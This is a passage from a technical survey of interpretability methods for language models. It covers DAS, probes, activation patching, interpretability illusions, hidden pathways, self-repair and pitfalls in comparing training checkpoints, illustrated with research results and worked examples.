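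A probe for the same property and a difference of class means both use only activations and labels. Neither uses the model's output, so either can produce a direction that separates the sentences well but has no effect on the verb. A DAS direction must be one along which the base and the source differ, because otherwise the swap would change nothing, and the model's later layers must respond to the change.

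In a network with 16 neurons per layer, trained on the task with pairs, DAS reached 100% accuracy in the first layer for the algorithm that checks both pairs. Matches that used whole neurons reached at most 73%. For an algorithm that only stores the first object, DAS stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. These scores come from the data DAS was trained on, but the gap between the two algorithms is still informative because DAS had the same flexibility to fit both.

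Even a perfect score can be misleading. Geiger and colleagues also studied a BERT model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another when they differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a perfect match between the model and an algorithm with a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But when they split up the part of the activation that seemed to hold this relation, they could recover the two words themselves almost perfectly. BERT was apparently storing the two words separately there and had not yet computed the relation between them.

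### CausalGym

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compares DAS with probes and other ways of choosing a direction. The benchmark has 29 tasks on English grammar, such as subject-verb agreement after openings like "The author near the senators". Each task has 400 training examples and 100 test examples, made by using 200 and 50 sentence pairs in both orders. The paper tests Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

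They measured the effect of a swap by the log odds-ratio. When the base is singular and the source is plural, this is

log [ (*p*(is) / *p*(are) before the swap) × (*p*(are) / *p*(is) after the swap) ]

The score equals the fall in the logit difference between "is" and "are". If the difference goes from 2 to −1.5, the score is 3.5. For each layer, Arora and colleagues took the largest average effect at any position in the sentence, then averaged these values over the layers. They reasoned that anything in the input that affects the output must be somewhere in the residual stream at every layer.

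DAS is the only one of these methods that trains on the model's output, so they added a control task to measure its flexibility. They kept the sentence pairs but replaced the two answers with "dog" and "give". Whether a subject is plural should not affect a model's choice between these words, so a method that can make it do so is exploiting something other than the model's grammar. At each site, they subtracted the control task score from the real task score and called the result selectivity, a term from Hewitt and Liang.

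The table gives averages over all tasks for the one-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| What the swap replaces | Log odds-ratio | After subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Probe direction | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference of class means | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| The whole activation | 4.23 | 4.29 |

DAS has by far the largest effect on the output, but it loses most of its score when the control score is subtracted, and it ends up behind the probe. This is because DAS can learn a new direction for "dog" and "give", while the probe uses the same direction in both tasks. The probe's score rises after the subtraction, so its control score must be negative, which means that swapping along its direction sometimes pushes "dog" and "give" the wrong way. DAS stayed slightly ahead after the subtraction in the three smallest models, but the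 probe was ahead from 160 million parameters upwards.

DAS's flexibility accounts for much more of its score on some tasks than on others. On agreement in sentences like "The author near the senators", DAS scored 5.81 and the probe 4.78. After the subtraction, DAS scored 4.74 and the probe 6.26. Another task uses sentences that begin "While the students dressed the comedian", where a comma after "dressed" changes which word should come next. On this task, DAS scored 21.13 before the subtraction and 2.85 after it. Swapping the whole activation, including the DAS direction, scored only 4.12. Much of the DAS effect must therefore come from combining the source's value along one direction with the rest of the base's activation, a mixture the model doesn't normally produce.

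The reversal is good evidence that DAS can have a large effect without finding the direction the model uses, but weaker evidence that the probe found that direction. DAS trains separately for the real answers and the arbitrary ones, so its success with "dog" and "give" doesn't show how much of its effect on "is" and "are" is spurious. It could have found the model's own mechanism for "is" and "are" and an accident of the weights for "dog" and "give".

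### Untrained models and flexible maps

An untrained network has no learned mechanism to find, so it is a useful check on DAS. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks that performed at chance on the task with pairs. It could not control the answers of small networks, but it partly could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, presumably because a larger space contains more directions that happen to work. Arora and colleagues used CausalGym to follow two grammatical tasks through training, and they also found effects in an untrained Pythia model.

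In these cases the method could only rotate the activation or choose a direction in it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map from activations to variables can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
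- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The argument depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every activation identifies its input, a flexible enough map can in effect recover the base and source inputs, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map then does the computation, while the network only has to output the result. Pimentel and colleagues' argument about probes also relies on activations still containing all the information in the input.

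The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end in "Juana". The algorithm's one variable is the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, interchange accuracy reached 100% in untrained Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect interchange accuracy at every checkpoint, including step 0. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes the network can do the task.

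### Narrower maps and harder tests

One obvious response is to allow only linear maps. In the same experiment, linear maps did poorly on the untrained model and improved roughly as the model did. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they can't justify the preference formally. A linear map will also miss any variable that the model encodes nonlinearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, wrote that nobody had yet found such a variable in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks do have them. Sutter and colleagues read the evidence differently and think some concepts are nonlinear. There is much the same disagreement over simple and complex probes, and neither is settled.

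Using only linear maps does not remove the problem. CausalGym's swaps use a single direction, the most restricted kind of linear map, and DAS could still link grammatical number to the words "dog" and "give". *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also join two directions that are unrelated in the model.

A better reply is to test the map on data that differ from its training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their nonlinear maps failed, which suggests that the maps had memorised the training names. New sentences aren't always different enough, though. DAS still did well on the arbitrary answers in CausalGym, where the test sentences don't appear in the training set but come from the same templates.

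In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran more demanding tests on Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a price and told the model to answer "yes" if the price lay between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and "no" otherwise. Using a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs, they tested an algorithm that checks whether the price is above the lower limit. They trained the map on the range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, then applied it to the range from 2.51 to 5.51. Interchange accuracy was 94% on the first range and 95% on the second. A map for a similar algorithm, which checks both limits, scored 83% both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". Alpaca's own accuracy in those two tests was 84%. The "True"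 and "False" test matters most here, because a direction that merely pushed the model towards the word "yes" should have failed it.

They then repeated the search on an untrained model of the same design. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token. Always giving the most common answer would score 66%, so the best result was only three percentage points above that baseline. That result fell to 0% on every transfer test, and also when they moved the map to another untrained model with a different seed.

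Passing such tests makes it much more likely that the variable is real, but it doesn't single out one algorithm. In the main experiment, Alpaca matched the algorithm that checks only the lower limit in 90% of swaps and the one that checks both limits in 86%, while two other algorithms matched at most 70% and 72%. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found more generally that many algorithms can fit the same network. Wu and colleagues accept this, and say that a perfect score would identify a correct description of the model, but that there might be others.

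## When does a successful intervention mislead?

An intervention can produce exactly the predicted answer through a route that the model doesn't use on natural inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen in a network with three hidden units that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input *x*, the hidden units and the output are

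*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

The input affects the output only through the third unit. The first unit is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is 0 for every input.

Suppose a researcher patches from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third unit. The base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5). The patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the base, which gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the source's. This happens because the disconnected unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch turns that difference into a change in the dormant unit. The direction therefore seems to carry *x*, although patching either of those units alone would have left the output at 1.

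### The dormant pathway in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the name task that Zhang and Nanda also studied. A sentence mentions Mary and John, then has John give something to someone, and the model should finish it with "Mary". The model does this partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had traced this position signal through attention heads and found that the layer-8 MLP contributed little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to search for a direction in the activations of that MLP's 3,072 hidden neurons. The MLP's output has 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation are disconnected from the output.

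The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the two names. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The residual stream has no fully disconnected directions, so for that case the researchers removed the part of the patched direction that three important attention heads could not read.

| What the patch replaces | Layer-8 MLP (%) | Residual stream after layer 8 (%) |
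|---|---|---|
| DAS direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. Overfitting doesn't explain this, because the test sentences used new names and templates. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require the MLP to have learned anything about names. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components passing information through the residual stream. They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream itself, since everything the model passes on at that position has to go through it.

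The same mechanism may explain why ROME can edit facts at layers where causal tracing finds little effect. Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by intervening on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the interventions almost completely failed.

### The dispute over "illusions"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these results illusions. They argue that a genuine direction can also fail when its disconnected part, which cannot affect the output, is removed. In the toy network, the genuine direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

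This counterexample depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining part to length 1, which makes the output 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic gives the opposite result. However, the misleading direction would also pass the rescaled test, because this network's output depends on only one direction in its hidden layer. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works.

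Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. They take this to mean that DAS found nothing in the MLP. They add that the logit difference can fall by about 50% without changing the answer, for example if the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts the logit difference by half matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

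Makelov and colleagues also reported the effect for factual recall, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. As Wu and colleagues point out, this shows only that some direction can force one particular answer. Both groups find that GPT-2 carries the position of the names in the residual stream after layer 8. Neither establishes how often an intervention that reliably changes the answer does so through the wrong mechanism.

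### Leaving the natural distribution

The patched activation in the toy network, (3, 2, 1), is off-distribution, because no input produces it. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is common. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates can produce a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also found that DAS, mean-difference patching (adding the difference between two class averages) and sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from learned features, all moved activations away from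 the natural distribution.

Such a move is harmless to many claims if the rest of the network ignores it. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix *W*, and an edit adds a vector *v* for which *Wv* = 0, then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*. It is potentially harmful if it switches on a unit that natural inputs leave off. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a network assigns an input to class A if these three units add up to more than 0:

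- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, *h*₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. Unit 3, which takes these activations as input, outputs 0 for all four. The average for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this vector to either class-B activation changes the network's answer to A. When the vector is added to (0, 0, 1, 1), the score comes from unit 1, which also responds to a natural class-A input. When it is added to (0, 0, 1, 0), the score comes entirely from unit 3. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway.

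Each unit divides the space of activations in two and switches on only on one side of the boundary. The size of an edit doesn't determine whether it crosses a boundary that matters. Whether a crossing is a problem also depends on the claim. Crossings don't matter if a researcher only wants to show that a direction can control the output. An edit that looks harmless on one set of prompts may change the answer on another, so Grant and colleagues advise testing interventions in varied contexts.

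Their remedy is to make DAS keep its edited activations close to natural ones. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the values the swap is meant to produce, and add a penalty for distance from that average:

total loss = DAS loss + ε × distance penalty

In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small ε brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange accuracy. In small artificial networks, a version of the penalty restricted to the causal directions also helped the learned directions transfer to new classes. But the penalty applies to harmless and harmful departures alike, and Grant and colleagues say it isn't guaranteed to eliminate hidden pathways.

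### Planting the wrong mechanism

In a real model, nobody knows which successful interventions used the wrong route, so it is hard to test a method for detecting them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting hidden pathways in four models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

max(0, *u · x* − *b*)

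where *x* is the input to a later MLP, *u* is a chosen direction, and *b* is slightly higher than *u · x* ever gets on the benchmark prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, but an intervention can push *x* far enough to switch it on. If an intervention produced the expected answer and the answer changed back when Liu and Chen switched the pathway off, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in all, and planted pathways for two tasks, subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she".

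One way to detect these cases is to measure how far the edited activation is from its nearest natural neighbour. Liu and Chen's alternative looks at what happens later in the model:

1. Record the range of values that each later MLP neuron takes on natural prompts with the same answer.
2. Repeat the intervention while clamping every neuron to its range.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears, as a share of its typical preference.

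They also tried a version that first moves each later layer's activation onto a surface fitted to similar natural activations. The table shows each method's AUROC for separating wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. Each range covers both tasks and all four models. In the last column, the pathway acts through 128 neurons but keeps each one within its natural range, so only their combination is unusual.

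| Detection method | Some units leave their natural range | Every unit stays in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving to the natural surface, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

In most cases, distance from natural activations was at or below chance at distinguishing wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. On the pronoun task it was below chance for every model, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activation can decide the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. If so, an edited activation that looks normal is weak evidence that the intervention worked through the model's own mechanism.

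Clamping works well when individual units leave their range, but some of that success comes from how the cases were labelled. When a pathway is made of new, silent units, clamping switches them off, which is almost what Liu and Chen did to label the cases. The in-range pathways are a fairer test, and clamping is unreliable on them. Fitting the natural surface usually helps in the larger models, but on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B the method still performs at about chance.

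The benchmark also shows that DAS readily uses hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, when DAS was trained on models with the more visible pathways, the planted units supplied most of the decision in 81–100% of successes, depending on the model and pathway. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen. High interchange accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the natural mechanism if an easier route is available. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly all to under 5%. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carried most of the genuine signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes still depended on the visible pathways despite the penalty.

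### How common is it in ordinary models?

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to models without planted pathways. They flagged a success if clamping removed more than the model's typical preference for an answer. For standard interventions, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen. They also tested the restricted form of DAS, which has to find a direction outside the main ones. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one main direction excluded, they flagged none of its 2,232 successes.

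The exceptions came from Qwen, where, with the same exclusion, Liu and Chen flagged 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on pronouns, all from interventions at the last token. The edits had pushed normally active neurons beyond their usual range rather than activating silent ones. The flagged successes are only candidates, because without a planted pathway nobody can confirm which pathway the model used. Later layers may also compensate for the clamping, which would distort the measurement.

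The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about failures in which the intervention pushes units outside their natural range. On planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when units left that range, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within it. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, and only about half of the later MLP layers in the two largest models. Liu and Chen edited the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider the safer place to intervene, so the results don't show how often interventions inside an MLP mislead.

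### Self-repair

Hidden pathways can make a component look more important than it is, while self-repair can make it look less important, because other components make up for the one a researcher has removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated (knocked out) one attention layer, another compensated. Training with dropout might have taught models to cope with missing parts, but the effect appeared even in models trained without it.

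In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit, excluding its effects through later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but replacing its output with one from unrelated text lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

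Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the rescaling step before the unembedding, which divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its size. Removing a helpful head often shortens this vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, which magnifies whatever else supports the right answer. This can happen even after the last layer, when no attention head or MLP is left to compensate.

"Repair" suggests that components change what they do when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they were already pushing in the other direction. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the model's ability to judge statements true or false. They varied those neurons' signal in steps, using a dose *λ* that is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed.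 Between those limits, a later component's contribution to the correct answer was close to a straight line:

contribution = constant + *γλ*

If *γ* is negative, the component opposes the main neurons, and it opposes them less as their signal weakens. Ablating the main neurons then makes the component appear to compensate for the damage. A component that switched on only after damage would instead stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted most of the variation at doses in between.

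Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues think it has one. Ahmad and colleagues have good evidence for the components they studied, and seven of ten attention heads in GPT-2 small's name task also fit the pattern. However, they chose the 81 components for their links to words like "true" and "false", and tested them on one kind of question.

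### Interaction effects

A component's measured effect also depends on the state of the rest of the model. In the earlier example of two attention heads that carry number to the verb, restoring head A raised the score from −2 to 3 when either head was enough, but corrupting it left the score at 3. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the gap between these effects an interaction:

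interaction = clean − (A restored) − (A corrupted) + corrupted = 3 − 3 − 3 + (−2) = −5

The effect of corrupting A equals the effect of restoring it plus the interaction, which here is 5 + (−5) = 0. If the model needs both heads, the interaction is +5, and corrupting A has a larger effect than restoring it.

The interaction is provably no larger than the product of three quantities: how much the component's output changes between the two inputs, how much the signals that bypass the component change, and how sharply the later layers' response curves. If the later layers respond linearly, the interaction is zero however different the inputs are. Otherwise, the possible error grows as the inputs become less alike.

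Researchers can rank attention heads by importance by either restoring or corrupting them, and the two rankings agree more when the paired sentences are closely matched. On subject-verb agreement, where the two sentences differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On the task with Mary and John, the correlation was 0.919 when the second sentence swapped the names, but 0.509 when it differed more, and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Using closely matched sentences is therefore an easy precaution.

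Choosing one type of patch doesn't solve the problem. Corrupting heads one at a time misses the backup heads in GPT-2, because their interactions are negative, while restoring heads one at a time misses those that are useful only when others are active. The effects of single heads also don't add up to the effect of the group. Ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, which is less than ablating just the 26 heads in the known circuit did.

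### A matched position as a control

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used a control that deals with several of these problems. They gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own answers and asked how confident it was. They suspected that the model had already stored its confidence at the line break after the answer, before it reached the request for a rating. To test this, they made edits at the line break and, as a control, made the same edits one token later.

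Pushing the activation at the line break towards high or low confidence changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. When the researchers hid the answer by replacing its token vectors with averages, restoring the line break's activation brought back part of the original confidence. Replacing that activation with an average in an otherwise normal run partly disrupted the rating. The same edits had no noticeable effect at the next token, which served as the control. The edits moved activations by comparable amounts at both positions, and within the natural variation between questions, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. A probe could decode confidence at both positions, so probing alone would not have shown which one affected the rating.

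The researchers then moved the line break's activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, which lowered the rating. Moving it in the opposite direction raised the rating. Moving it between questions with the same confidence had much less effect, so the change didn't come merely from inserting another question's activation.

The control position can't rule out a hidden pathway that starts at the line break, and Liu and Chen's results show that a natural-looking activation can't either. Kumaran and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't involve inserting activations. When they stopped the final position from attending to the line break in a short prompt, the model's rating changed in up to 21% of cases, compared with about 10% when they blocked the control token. In a longer prompt, blocking the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information could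 reach the final position through the many tokens in between.

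## What can go wrong when checkpoints are compared?

Each checkpoint is a different network, so a timeline of learning can be wrong even if every probe and intervention behind it is sound. Researchers have to decide what counts as having learned something, and separate the change they care about from everything else that changes during training. They also have to trust that the checkpoint files are labeled correctly, and some files for one popular model were not.

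### The public checkpoints

EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, first released 16 models in eight sizes. It trained each size once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a copy without duplicates. Every model has 154 checkpoints: step 0, the powers of two from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step up to 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens. Models trained on the same version of the Pile read it in the same order, so researchers can compare sizes step by step. But agreement between sizes isn't independent evidence. If the models learned something from an unusual batch at step 50,000, they would all show it at the same time.

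The original suite has one run per size and dataset, so it can't show how much a result depends on the seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, for a total of 50 including the original runs. Each seed changes both the initial weights and the contents of the batches, so a difference between two runs could come from either. An older suite, MultiBERTs, has 25 BERT models with different seeds, but only five of them have intermediate checkpoints, with 28 each.

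The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), let researchers check whether findings hold in stronger models. Ai2's *OLMo 2* page describes models trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as Pythia, and Ai2 released the models described in *Olmo 3* in November 2025. These models are trained in stages, which makes it harder to place their checkpoints on a single timeline. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) explains that for the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2, Ai2 tried several data orders in the middle stage and merged the resulting models at each size, so neither final model is the end of a single series of checkpoints. The step counter can also restart between stages. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) uses separate axes for the stages of OLMoE, a related model whose second stage runs from step 5,000 to 23,842 after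 a first stage of 1.2 million steps.

Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents the newest suite, which was designed as a successor to Pythia. It has five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and 1,707 checkpoints, mostly 1,000 steps apart. That spacing is too wide to follow the first few hundred steps of training, which Pythia covers well. The larger models were also pretrained on more data, with totals ranging from 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens, so a difference between sizes could be due to the size or the data.

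### What counts as onset

Suppose a researcher tests one model on two tasks where guessing scores 50%. These invented accuracies are percentages.

| Step | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 50 | 52 | 60 | 75 | 82 | 86 | 91 | 94 | 95 | 96 |
| Task B | 50 | 54 | 62 | 66 | 67 | 68 | 69 | 69 | 70 | 70 |

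Which task the model learns first depends on the definition of onset.

| Criterion | Onset of A | Onset of B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 70% | 2,000 | 64,000 |
| Accuracy of 90% | 16,000 | Never |
| Half of the final gain over guessing | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Steepest rise per doubling of steps | 1,000–2,000 | 512–1,000 |
| Steepest rise per step | 512–1,000 | 512–1,000 |

A comes first if the test is when each reaches a fixed accuracy, but B comes first if the test is when each reaches a given share of its final gain. This is because B has less far to go. It reaches half its gain at 60% accuracy, while A has to reach 73%. B also comes first if the test is when accuracy rises most steeply in log time. If the rise is measured per step instead, A's steepest rise moves to an earlier interval, because 8 points in 488 steps is slightly faster than 15 points in 1,000.

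These criteria are all valid, but they measure different things. A fixed accuracy shows when the model became good at a task, while a share of the final gain shows when it had done most of its learning for that run. The second criterion depends on when training stopped. The model reaches 90% of its final gain on Task A at step 32,000, but if the run had ended at step 4,000, the same criterion would give 4,000. A share of the final gain is therefore a poor criterion for comparing models that trained for different lengths of time.

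Researchers also have to decide whether an ability must last to count as learned. Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *LensLapse*, followed a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at step 8,000, but it was on top at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints they examined, and was not on top for most of the period from step 12,000 to 56,000. It would therefore be misleading to say that the model learned the fact at step 8,000.

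In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used binary search to find when a model gains an ability without testing every checkpoint. If the model fails at the middle checkpoint, the search moves to the later half, and otherwise to the earlier half. This works only if the model never loses an ability after gaining it. They checked that this held for their tasks, but on the Tokyo prompt the search could easily miss the first crossing.

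### Between two checkpoints

If a model fails a test at step 1,000 and passes it at step 2,000, and these are consecutive checkpoints, the ability could have appeared anywhere between them, and a better test won't narrow that range. Baherwani and colleagues report the midpoint, which here could be off by up to 500 steps, or about a billion tokens, in either direction. If two abilities both appear in that gap, their order is unknown. A gap of 1,000 steps matters much less at step 100,000, where it is only 1% of the training so far.

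Important changes can happen between two consecutive checkpoints. Induction heads help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. Barez and colleagues recount that these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. In Pythia, that window would run from about step 1,200 to step 2,400 and contain only the checkpoint at step 2,000.

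When saved checkpoints are too far apart to show when a change happened, one remedy is to train the model again and save more often. teys7007's *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* describes a run saved every 50 steps during an early period when the model does worse than chance on the task with Mary and John. Its low point came at step 2,850, between the released checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 3,000. Because this is a new run, it can't show exactly when the original model reached its low point.

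### Jumps that come from the metric

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models look sudden only because of the metric. The same can happen over training. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of a fully correct answer is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that probability rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%, so the score on an exact-match test stays near zero and then rises sharply. The average log probability per token would improve steadily. Yao and colleagues' paired scoring of agreement has a similar but milder effect.

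Not every jump is caused by the choice of metric. Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability that Pythia models gave to the right answer on a task that required repeating a sequence. In the run they plot, the probability stayed very low and then rose abruptly between two checkpoints. The step at which it rose varied from seed to seed, though larger models learned the task earlier on average. In the smaller models, some seeds never learned it. Probability is a continuous metric, but it doesn't rise in proportion to the logits, so the logits or the loss would be a better test of whether the metric produced the jump.

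In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared training runs by loss as well as accuracy. They took a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, using 80 different seeds. They then trained each copy on news mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the copies split into two groups. One stayed near 0% accuracy because it never learned the answer format, and the other reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The copies also split when measured by loss (*p* < 0.001), so the accuracy threshold hadn't created the two groups. This is good evidence that runs can fall into distinct groups rather than vary continuously. It is weaker evidence about how fast any one run changes, because the groups are based on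 the finished models.

Averaging can also make sudden change look gradual. If ten runs each jump from 0% to 100%, one at step 1,000, the next at step 2,000 and so on, the average climbs by 10 points every 1,000 steps. Researchers should plot each run separately as well as the average.

How much seeds matter depends on the measurement. van der Wal and colleagues found that average benchmark scores were mostly consistent across seeds. Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both with 410 million parameters and sudden spikes in their loss. But on individual questions, runs of the same size agreed only moderately by the end of training, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. The point at which a model first gets a single fact or sentence right is therefore likely to vary more between runs than the point at which its benchmark score starts to rise.

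### Retrained and frozen probes

A researcher who wants to follow grammatical number through training can train a new probe at every checkpoint, or train one probe and apply it to all of them.

Retraining the probe at each checkpoint shows whether the property is decodable there, but differences between checkpoints can reflect how easily the probe learns as well as changes in the model. The penalty on large weights, λ‖*w*‖², can cause the first kind of difference. If activations double in size and nothing else changes, a probe with weights half as large gives the same outputs, and its penalty falls to a quarter. The penalty therefore constrains the later probe less, so its accuracy can rise even though the model encodes nothing new. Standardising the activations at each checkpoint removes this problem. Researchers should also use the same training sentences throughout and repeat the control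 task at every checkpoint, including step 0.

Freezing the probe avoids this but creates another problem. Suppose that at the end of training, plural subjects have the activation (0, 1) and singular ones (0, −1), so the probe uses the direction (0, 1). At an earlier checkpoint, the same sentences gave (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The frozen probe gives every early sentence a score of 0, as if grammatical number were missing, but a retrained probe would separate them perfectly because the representation has only rotated by 90 degrees. A frozen probe can still show when a particular direction came to carry number, but its failure doesn't mean that the information was absent.

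The direction a probe finds often rotates between checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues retrained probes for seven linguistic tasks at successive checkpoints and measured the angle between each probe and the next. The angles rose until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000, and then fell to around 20 degrees by the end. The probes' scores on most tasks were stable by then in all but the smallest models, so the directions kept moving after the scores had settled. Some of the 20 degrees may come from the probes rather than the model, since two probes trained on the same checkpoint can also differ. Training several probes on each checkpoint would show how large that difference is.

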